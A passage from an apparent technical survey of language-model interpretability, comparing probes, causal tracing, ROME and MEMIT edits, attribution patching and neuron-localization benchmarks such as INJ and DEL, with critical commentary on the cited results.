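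*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tracked readability and causal influence at eight points in the training of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. From training step 1,000 onward, probes distinguished the right answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.990. The models' own outputs improved much later. In the largest model, their AUC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no effect distinguishable from that of a random push in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It made the answers worse in four cases early in training and better in one case.

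Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The data support early readability better than later causal influence, since in most models the direction had no detectable influence even at the end of training. Probes that are near-perfect after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps may also be detecting something simple in the prompt, which a comparison with an untrained model could reveal. The failed pushes along the direction don't show that the model doesn't use the information, because a direction that is good for reading a value may not be good for changing it.

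### Causal but hard to read

The mismatch also occurs in reverse. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer image model to count objects and compared linear probes with activation patching. In the middle layers, probes could read the count only poorly, but copying one object's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's count from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from the objects' activations with more than 90 percent accuracy, but patching those activations had no effect.

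In a language model, no information can move from "le" to the end of the prompt after the last attention sublayer. A probe might read "Seattle" from the final vector at "le" with perfect accuracy, yet changing that vector could not affect the answer. Researchers who find high probe accuracy late in the network therefore need to check whether any later component can still read from that position.

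A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to infer a task from examples. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, inserting a vector steered the output even though the logit lens, a tuned lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to read the answer.

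### Whether hidden states know more than the output

Probes sometimes identify the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the model contains knowledge that its answers don't show. In McGovern and colleagues' study, probes scored 0.93 on parallel phrases, while prompting similar Llama models gave only 0.17 to 0.18. But distance alone scored 0.98, so the gap may have little to do with knowledge of rhetoric.

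Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported a similar gap for facts. Using 50 questions, they averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, then chose the candidate answer whose activation pointed furthest in that direction. In five models, this method beat choosing the answer with the highest log-probability by up to 32 percentage points on science and general knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the margin was 38 to 52 points. As a detector of wrong answers, the direction had an AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. However, a direction found on science questions did not carry over to TruthfulQA, so the activations do not seem to contain one general signal of correctness. The method also had the benefit of labelled examples, and log-probability is only one way to use a model's output.

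Studies that compare hidden states with stronger alternatives find much smaller gains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) adds hidden states to a predictor that already uses the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.029 in a Qwen model and 0.060 in a Llama model. On a second task, where the output-based predictor was already close to perfect, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether answers were correct only 2.4 percentage points better than the best method that used the prompt alone, a difference within the noise. A probe for correctness may therefore be detecting, in large part, how hard the question is. Its performance can peak at layer 16 even if that layer contains none of the answers.

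### What a layer-wise curve establishes

A layer-wise curve is good evidence of when information is available in a particular form. If a probe at "le" predicts the right city for landmarks it wasn't trained on, and does clearly better than a probe given only the landmark's name, the model has made the city readable at that position by that layer. The information arrived no later than the first layer where this happens, but it may have been there earlier in a form the probe could not read, as "plasma" was in GPT-2.

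The layer where a probe is most accurate isn't necessarily where the model uses the information or stores it. Jiang compared probe accuracy with the effect of removing the probe's direction from one layer at a time, which measures how sensitive the model is to a disturbance in that layer. For nesting depth in brackets, the probe on Pythia-160M did best in layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage in layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 points. In Pythia-410M, the probe did best in layer 22, but removing its direction did the most damage in layer 9.

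## Does the location found predict where an edit works?

If causal tracing finds where a model stores its facts, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. This should also hold for individual facts, so a fact whose tracing effect peaks at layer 18 should be easier to change there than at layer 6.

### Rank-one model editing

Meng and colleagues developed an editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), to test their account of storage. ROME changes the output matrix W of a single MLP sublayer, which it treats as a memory that returns a value v for a key k, so that Wk ≈ v. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

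1. Run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random beginning. Record the sublayer's neuron activations at the last subject token, and average them to get the key k\*.
2. Search by gradient descent for a vector v\* that leads the model to answer "Paris" when it replaces the sublayer's output at that token. The search also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark remains a tower.
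3. Change W so that it returns v\* for k\*.

The third step needs no training, because the best update has an exact formula:

W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly the neurons tend to be active together. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

W_new k − Wk = s · (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

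The factor s is 1 for the Space Needle's own key. If s is 0.05 for another landmark, that landmark's output moves by a twentieth of the difference between the Space Needle's new and old values. W_new has the smallest squared error on the existing key-value pairs of any matrix that returns v\* for k\*.

None of these steps depends on where the model stored "Seattle". The search in step 2 can return any output that makes the later layers produce "Paris", and an experimenter can run it at any layer.

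### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

Three measures describe how well an edit worked:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.
- Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of the prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

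The table gives Meng and colleagues' results for 7,500 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, in percent.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning changed the answer as reliably as ROME, but the fine-tuned model often gave the new answer for neighbouring subjects too. Dai and colleagues' method, which edits the neurons found by gradient attribution, had little effect, although they developed it for BERT, not a GPT model.

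Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits generalized best at the last subject token in layer 18, close to layer 17, where the MLP tracing effect had peaked. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts and how. However, both results are averages over many facts, so they could agree even if a fact whose tracing effect peaks at layer 30 were just as easy to edit at layer 18 as any other.

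### A test on individual facts

Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an update over several layers, normally edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9. For many of the facts, tracing effects peaked outside this range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time, took the largest effect at any token, and expressed it as a fraction of the probability lost to noise. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and calculated a rewrite score:

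rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. Raising "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51, for instance, gives a score of 0.5.

Edits generally did not work better where tracing effects were stronger. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent, and both together explained 94.8 percent.

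These percentages overstate the contrast. The average rewrite score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last one, layer 28. The choice of layer therefore mattered mainly at layer 28, and scores at the other layers varied too little for tracing to explain much. Paraphrases are a better test, because the choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent of the variance in their scores. Adding the tracing effect still raised this to only 30.3 percent. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for rewriting, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, the relationship with tracing was slightly negative at most layers.

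Hase and colleagues found the same result in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. They also repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, in case the result arose because most facts are spread across every layer. For these facts, adding tracing raised the explained variance only from 92.7 to 92.9 percent.

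### Giving tracing its best chance

Inserting a false answer differs from causal tracing, which starts from a noisy subject and measures the recovery of the true answer. Hase and colleagues designed four other editing tasks to resemble tracing more closely. They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning, one on a single layer and one on five, which both limited how much any weight could change. The last column shows the most that tracing added to the explained variance in rewrite scores for any of the four methods.

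| Task | Input | Goal of the edit | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Normal prompt | Give a new, false answer | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Normal prompt | Give the answer the model produces after noise | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Normal prompt | Make the true answer less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Normal prompt | Make the true answer more probable | 1.1 points |
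| Fact forcing | Prompt with a noisy subject | Give the true answer | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as tracing. It was the only task where tracing results had a clear positive relationship with edit success, and only with fine-tuning. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer for each fact from its tracing results. The result for erasure matters more in practice, since one would expect knowing where a fact is stored to help most with removing it.

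The experiments used short English prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters. They compared only MLP layers, so they do not show that tracing is equally uninformative about which token position or type of sublayer to edit.

### Why the two can come apart

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. They summarize their view as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." For example, if layers 12 to 17 add 6 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit in layer 6 that adds 15 to the logit of "Paris" can change the answer without removing the contribution to "Seattle".

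This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLP sublayers could store any given fact. If that conjecture is right, tracing should be a poor guide to the best layer within that range. But Hase and colleagues find it puzzling that an edit can work in so many places, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite 2021 work by Sumu Zhao and colleagues as evidence that layers can change places with little effect, while Hase and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

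Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that a subject must pass through several layers before the model can answer, and they propose that an edit works by changing a necessary step in this processing, even if the knowledge comes from elsewhere. They did not test this by editing weights. Their explanation also fits poorly with successful edits in late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the subject's vectors needed no further processing after about layer 5 on average, yet ROME could rewrite facts in GPT-J by editing layers as late as 25. The models differ, but if GPT-J also finishes processing the subject early, overriding is the better explanation for these late edits.

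Tracing may also be an unreliable measure of where a fact is. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layers 12 and 20 with two other wordings. This variation would weaken any correlation between the traced location and the success of edits tested on paraphrases. It explains less of Hase and colleagues' result for rewrite scores, because they traced and edited each fact with the same prompt.

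### Edits at randomly chosen attention heads

If an edit can override information from elsewhere in the model, a successful edit at a located site is weak evidence that the knowledge is stored there, unless edits at other sites do worse. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for truthfulness, the tendency to avoid common misconceptions, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method used probes to find the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones, then made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output.

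Wang and Veitch first applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. These edits did much worse than edits to the located heads, often with no noticeable effect on truthfulness. But this difference may not mean that the located heads are better places to edit. The method calculates its vectors from the same activations as its probes, so it may produce poor vectors for heads where the probes do badly.

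They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using 6,560 pairs of true and false answers. If o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer and W_O is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream, the edit adds

(a · o) · W_O b

where training sets the vectors a and b, and b is zero for every head outside the chosen set. With this edit, the 16 located heads did about as well as training all the heads. However, the random sets that had failed earlier often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the fully trained model. None of the five had high probe accuracy.

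These edits are less local than they appear, because the formula restricts b to the chosen heads but not a. The strength of an edit to one head can therefore depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, and the edits were trained on thousands of examples, so the result may not apply to a single fact in an MLP sublayer. The result still shows that comparing located sites with random ones can mislead if the editing method itself favours the located sites. The located heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which suggests they may be more closely tied to how the model ranks given answers than to what it writes.

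### Entities and relations

Most editing experiments change only the object of a fact triple. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared edits to an entity with edits to the relation. They reasoned that both change the same fact, so either kind of edit should carry over to the other. The table gives the percentage of correct new outputs after editing with ROME.

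| Model | What the edit changed | Score for the entity | Score for the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Entity | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 27.9 | 100.0 |
| GPT-J | Entity | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| GPT-J | Relation | 31.0 | 100.0 |

Edits to the relation mostly failed to change the entity. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store entities and relations separately, but the table alone doesn't support this. ROME ties a new output to a particular key, so an edit made with one kind of prompt may fail on another kind, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

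The comparison also lacks scores for the unedited models. After three other methods edited relations in GPT-2 XL, entity scores were between 22.3 and 23.9 percent, close to the 22.2 percent that Meng and colleagues report for the unedited model on CounterFact, so these edits may have left the entities almost unchanged. The high relation scores after entity edits are harder to interpret. With MEMIT, the relation score was 97.3 percent after an edit to the entity but only 91.4 percent after an edit to the relation itself, perhaps because the unedited model would already have done well on the relation test.

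Wei and colleagues also repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. The strongest effects then appeared in higher MLP layers and in middle-to-upper attention layers. So tracing can give two different locations for the same fact, depending on which part of the prompt the experimenter corrupts.

### Reversed facts and synonyms

A paraphrase usually keeps the subject's name and changes the words around it. Niu and colleagues used two harder tests. The symmetry test checks whether a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada also completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". It used 234 facts in one direction and 703 in the other. The synonym test, which used 568 facts, checks whether a model edited to place the philosopher Anaxagoras in the field of linguistics also calls him a linguist.

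In GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, ROME succeeded on 96 to 100 percent of the edited prompts, but its symmetry and synonym scores were much lower. After one edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues also cite a test by Yao and colleagues that measures whether edits carry over to related facts. For example, if an edit changes someone's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also change the city where that person studied from Dublin to Boston. Edits passed this test about 50 percent of the time but worked on paraphrases about 90 percent of the time.

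ROME's formula helps explain both failures. The edit to Canada's capital changes what the sublayer returns for the key "Canada", but a model completing "Rome is the capital of" has not yet processed "Canada". "Tooth pain" may produce a key quite different from the one for "toothache", which would make the factor s small. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME edits only one direction of a fact.

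Niu and colleagues take these failures as further evidence that MLP sublayers don't store knowledge. But the symmetry test is weaker evidence about where facts are stored than their conclusion implies. Models often learn facts in only one direction during ordinary training too (the reversal curse), so a one-way edit may resemble the way a model normally stores a fact. The tests do show that an edit can score almost perfectly on efficacy while leaving much of what should follow from the new fact unchanged.

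### What tracing got right

Causal tracing led researchers to the early-to-middle MLP sublayers, where ROME edits work well. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other positions. Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention in late layers, but the model mostly learned to repeat the new answer without generalizing.

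Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of severing the MLP sublayers and severing attention differ most, though it also tests eight candidate ranges directly. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) finds that edits are better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. Like Meng and colleagues' comparison, these results concern typical locations, so tracing can help find a good region on average even if it can't identify the best layer for a particular fact.

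Editing the traced layers may work only slightly better than editing layers chosen in a simpler way. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to the traced layers of a Gemma 3 model succeeded 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent for edits to the last three layers. The traced layers did better on a finer test of generalization (75.0 against 70.9 percent) but worse on a finer test of specificity (17.4 against 19.8 percent). *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* chooses layers by measuring edit performance directly, because the best range of layers only partly overlaps with the traced range.

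Edits outside the MLP sublayers can also work. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), 10 percent of attention edits and 32 percent of edits to individual units succeeded in installing a new behaviour. Attention edits worked better when they also changed what the head attends to and matched the strength of the change to that head's usual scores. The paper therefore calls editing MLP sublayers a reasonable default rather than a necessity.

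### What a successful edit shows about storage

A successful edit shows that the weights at a site can control the answer, but not that the model originally retrieved the fact there, even if edits at every other site work less well. The best site to edit might only be the one from which a new signal most easily reaches the output.

Erasing a fact has the same problem if the experimenter does it by training the weights until the old answer becomes improbable. Such training can add a signal that suppresses "Seattle" while leaving intact the weights that produced that answer.

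## All methods on the same facts, and on facts planted in advance

Two localization methods may point to different places in a model only because the experiments used different models, prompts or token positions. Running several methods on the same facts in the same model rules out these explanations, but the methods can agree and still all be wrong. Some researchers have therefore trained a text or a mechanism into chosen parts of a network, so that they can check the methods against a known answer.

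### A network small enough to solve by hand

Methods can disagree even when every one of them is working correctly. Take the earlier pair of neurons, a and b, either of which is enough to produce the answer, and add a third unit, c. The input sets a and b to 1, and the output is

F = min(1, a + b)

The new unit, c, always copies a, but nothing later in the network reads it.

The table gives each unit's score under five methods. For the probe, suppose that *a* and *b* vary independently across other inputs, that each is 0 or 1 equally often, and that the experimenter tries to read *a* from one unit at a time.

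| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output lost by ablating the unit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output regained by restoring the unit after zeroing all three | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a probe for the value of a | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The gradient is zero because a + b is 2, well above the cap. Joint integrated gradients again split the credit because the output rises only over the first half of the path.

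All these numbers are correct, but each would be misleading on its own. The probe, for instance, can't distinguish a, which affects the output, from c, which doesn't. Ablating a and b together reduces the output from 1 to 0, which shows that each can compensate for the loss of the other.

Attention weights can be added to the example by letting a head supply a. Suppose the head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token with value 0 and a weight of 0.1 to a token with value 10. Then

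a = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 10 = 1

The token with the larger weight contributes nothing, and the other contributes 1. Attention knockout, however, has no effect on the output for either token. Blocking the token with value 10 moves all the weight to the other token and reduces a to 0, but b still produces the full output. Blocking the token with value 0 raises a to 10, and the cap keeps the output at 1.

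### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every site. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effects at all sites from a single gradient calculation. Let h be the activations in the run that the experimenter wants to patch, and let δ_i be the difference between the new value of activation *i* and its current value. If F is the measure of the model's answer, a Taylor expansion gives

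F(h + δ) = F(h) + Σ_i δ_i · ∂F/∂h_i + terms with products of two or more δ's

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order terms:

estimated effect of patching *i* = δ_i · ∂F/∂h_i

One forward run on each of the two prompts gives every δ_i, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

In the small network, the estimate depends on which run the experimenter starts from. In the zeroed run, a + b is below the cap, so both slopes are 1. The estimated effect of restoring either unit alone is 1, which is correct. The estimates for restoring both add up to 2, but the true effect is 1. In the intact run, both slopes are 0, so the estimated effect of removing both units is 0, although the output falls by 1.

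Joint integrated gradients avoid both errors, since the two scores of 0.5 add up to the true effect of 1. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes another possible remedy, which is to keep the second-order terms of the expansion. That can help when the response curves smoothly, but it would make no difference here, because the output is a straight line in both places and bends only at the cap.

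### The cost in model runs

The table compares how many runs each method needs for the nine-token Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass.

| Method | What it scores | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights or logit lens | Every head or every layer | 1 forward |
| Activation times gradient | Every activation | 1 forward, 1 backward |
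| Attribution patching | Every activation | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Attention knockout, one source | 48 ranges of layers | 49 forward |
| Causal tracing of the residual stream | 48 layers at 9 tokens | 434 forward |
| Joint integrated gradients, 20 steps | Every neuron at one token | 960 forward, 960 backward |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | Every neuron at one token | 307,201 forward |
| Probes | Every layer at one token | 1 forward per labelled example, plus training |

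Causal tracing is practical because it scores only 432 sites, though averaging over several noise samples multiplies the computation. Testing all 307,200 neurons individually takes about 700 times as much computation.

### How accurate the estimates are

For individual connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper interprets as estimates about twice the size of the exact effects. But the low slope could come mostly from scatter. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, and the correlation was about 0.52, so the estimated and exact effects had nearly the same spread. For one outlying connection, however, the full response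 curve reported in the paper flattened out, as in the small network, and the slope at the start of such a curve does overstate the effect.

Attention can produce the opposite error. Suppose a head gives one of two tokens a weight of 0.99, and patching its query vector would reduce that weight to 0.01. The softmax is so flat at 0.99 that the first-order estimate of the fall is 0.09, when the true fall is 0.98. *AtP* (2024) reports many such false negatives for query and key vectors. It recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model, which greatly reduces the number of missed components.

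The errors may be concentrated in a few components. In GPT-2, four accounted for 80 percent of the total error, according to *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026). Components also tended to have similar errors on different prompts, so an experimenter can make a few exact measurements and use them to correct the other estimates.

Attribution patching also works better on some models than on others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies it to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation of only 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. Changing the direction named in the instruction had the largest positive estimated effect of any change tested, but its exact effect was negative. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still calls the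 adequacy of the first-order approximation an open problem.

### Three methods on the same diffusion models

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Haewon Park and Yohan Jo checked their causal tracing results for the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream against two other methods, using the same pool of 1,209 facts throughout. They added eight mask tokens after each factual prompt and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask token.

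The gradient method multiplied each number in an MLP sublayer's output by the gradient of the answer's log-probability and added up the products. This is the same as attribution patching with zero as the new value, except for the sign. The ablation method set the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers to zero at the last subject token and measured the fall in log-probability. Park and Jo also edited facts in every window of four neighbouring layers and recorded how often the edits worked. The table gives the rank correlation across layers between each set of results and causal tracing, where 1 means that both rank the layers in the same order.

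| Compared with causal tracing | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Ablation of MLP outputs | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

All three localization methods pointed to early-to-middle MLP sublayers at the last subject token. Each method kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly in that method's clean run, so the facts were not exactly the same across methods. Restricting the comparison to shared facts changed the correlations by at most 0.01.

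This is good evidence that the broad region does not depend on the method, but the correlations make the agreement look more precise than it is. Each value covers a window of ten layers in a model of about 30, which makes the curves smooth. Any two smooth curves that are high in the early layers and fall towards the end will have a high rank correlation, even if their peaks are several layers apart. The curves are also averages over hundreds of facts, and the gradient scores are averages of absolute values, so a layer that opposes the answer counts as much as one that supports it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether the methods would choose the same layer for a particular fact, and none about whether they would choose the same neurons.

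Although the correlation with edits was low in Dream, Park and Jo selected layers 4 to 7 as the best editing window in both models, based on how often edits succeeded and carried over to paraphrases. In Dream, edits also worked well across a much broader range of layers, while the tracing effects declined after the early-to-middle layers. This matches what Hase and colleagues found in GPT-J.

The token position with the strongest tracing effect could also differ from the best position for editing. Park and Jo traced facts in six more models, and in five the MLP effect was strongest at the last subject token. In the sixth, a small diffusion model called DiffuGPT-m, it was strongest at the first subject token, but edits succeeded 91 percent of the time at the last subject token and 62 percent at the first.

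### Choosing edit layers in GPT-2 XL

Integrated gradients and causal tracing do not always locate knowledge in the same region of a model. In a short 2024 study, *Comparative Analysis of Techniques for Locating Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Chun and Hur averaged the results of both methods over 500 prompts in GPT-2 XL. Integrated gradients gave the highest scores to MLP sublayers near the bottom of the model, while causal tracing scored the middle layers highest. They then used ROME and MEMIT to edit facts from the question-answering dataset ZsRE in the layers each method had identified.

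| Editing method | Layers chosen by | Layers | Reliability | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Integrated gradients | 1 | 65.6 | 56.9 | 27.2 |
| ROME | Causal tracing | 17 | 99.9 | 67.8 | 35.0 |
| MEMIT | Integrated gradients | 1–5 | 48.3 | 88.0 | 31.7 |
| MEMIT | Causal tracing | 13–17 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 32.1 |

Reliability and locality correspond to efficacy and specificity in the earlier tests, and portability measures how well the change carries over to related questions. Chun and Hur conclude that tracing is better at finding concentrated knowledge and integrated gradients are better at preserving unrelated knowledge. The second conclusion holds only for MEMIT, since with ROME the layer chosen by tracing also had better locality. Even with MEMIT, the edits to layers 1 to 5 failed more often, and an edit that barely changes the model will leave unrelated facts alone.

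Tracing also had an advantage in this comparison, because it selected a layer next to the one where Meng and colleagues' ROME edits had generalized best. The comparison included no randomly chosen layers, so the result might show only that the lowest layers are a poor place to edit. In that case, layer 10 or layer 25 might have done as well as layer 17.

### Text planted in chosen neurons

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested methods against a known answer by training new text into neurons they had chosen in advance. They call this test the INJ benchmark, for "injection". The text came from 156 sentences defining things, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended.

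For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and randomly selected 1 percent or 0.1 percent of its MLP neurons across all layers. They trained only the output weights of these neurons, until the model could reproduce the sentence from its first token with an average probability of about 95 percent per token. They then tested five localization methods:

- **Activations** ranks neurons by how active they are while the model produces the text.
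- **Integrated gradients** follows Dai and colleagues and averages the scores over all tokens of the text.
- **Zero-Out** ablates one neuron at a time and ranks neurons by the damage.
- **Slimming** and **Hard Concrete**, which Chang and colleagues adapted from methods for shrinking networks, learn a mask for all neurons together.

The mask multiplies each neuron's activation by a number between 0 and 1. With the model's own weights frozen, training chooses these numbers to minimize

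loss on the text + λ · penalty for neurons left on

so the mask should keep only the neurons that the model needs for this text. Hard Concrete treats each number as a random switch during training.

Each method returned a fixed percentage of neurons from every layer, and Chang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the planted neurons that the method returned. When they planted text in 0.1 percent of neurons and let each method return 0.5 percent, Hard Concrete had a recall above 80 percent in three of four models. Random selection would have an average recall of 0.5 percent. Slimming came second, and both did substantially better than the other methods. Integrated gradients and Zero-Out did about equally well, and Activations was usually last, although it beat integrated gradients on the Pythia models at the lower planting rate.

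The list contains five times as many neurons as Chang and colleagues planted, so even with a recall of 80 percent, only 16 percent of the neurons on it are planted ones.

The neurons selected for planting may also not be exactly the ones that store the fact. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that training may leave some of them unused. They expected this to be less of a problem with fewer neurons, and all methods had higher recall at 0.1 percent than at 1 percent. The frozen weights also help the model produce the planted fact, since they already encode English grammar and many of the words.

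A planted sentence may differ from an ordinary fact in other ways. Chang and colleagues changed only the output weights, which determine what a neuron adds to the residual stream, and not the input weights, which determine what it responds to. Normal training changes both, along with the attention heads, which neither the planting nor the search included. They also selected neurons at random throughout the model, whereas most experiments on real facts find the strongest MLP effects in a limited range of layers. Finally, they trained the model on a single wording until it could recite it, so the test can't show whether a method would find neurons that work for every paraphrase of a fact.

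### Deleting text the model already knows

A second test by Chang and colleagues, the DEL benchmark, uses text that models had memorized during their original training, such as poems, Bible verses, postal addresses and computer code. No one knows which neurons hold these passages, so for each passage they ablated the neurons each method selected and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also measured this for all the other memorized passages, which should have been unaffected.

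The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after they ablated 0.5 percent of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. Each cell lists the fall for the target passage first, then for the other passages.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
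| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Chang and colleagues report that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order. This is broadly true for damage to the target passage, although integrated gradients beat Zero-Out in Pythia 2.8B. Ranking the methods by specificity (the first number divided by the second) instead puts integrated gradients first in all three models, narrowly in GPT-2 XL (12.0 against 11.9 for Hard Concrete) and clearly in Pythia 2.8B (14.4 against 5.1). The best method therefore depends on whether the aim is to remove a passage or to spare the others.

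Zero-Out measures the exact effect of removing each neuron, yet it was not the best at choosing a group of neurons to remove. This can happen in the small network, where ablating a or b alone has no effect but ablating both removes the whole output. A learned mask is fitted to all the neurons at once, which Chang and colleagues think is why learned masks do better. But a mask can also miss a backup. In the small network, it could keep a and switch off b, because one unit is enough to produce the output and keeping only one lowers the penalty. Ablating only a in the original network would still leave the output at 1.

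Some of the damage to other passages was to related ones. Ablating the neurons for one address also harmed other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have failed to separate their neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could find neurons that belong to just one of them.

Chang and colleagues also used this test to check whether a passage is concentrated in one layer. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the 301 neurons with the highest integrated gradients scores, either spread over 47 layers or all in one layer. Spreading the ablation out damaged the passage much more than confining it to one layer, except when that layer was at the very bottom, where the ablation also badly damaged the other passages. Chun and Hur's results with the same method and model pointed to the lowest layers, so their gradient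 scores may partly reflect general processing that every sentence needs.

Chang and colleagues point out that a fact can occur in many contexts and wordings, whereas a memorized passage is one long sequence of words. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes verbatim memory of a paragraph as spread over many triggers and entangled with the model's general abilities, unlike knowledge of a single fact. A method that locates memorized passages well might therefore do better or worse at locating a fact such as the capital of Ireland.

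### A circuit known in advance

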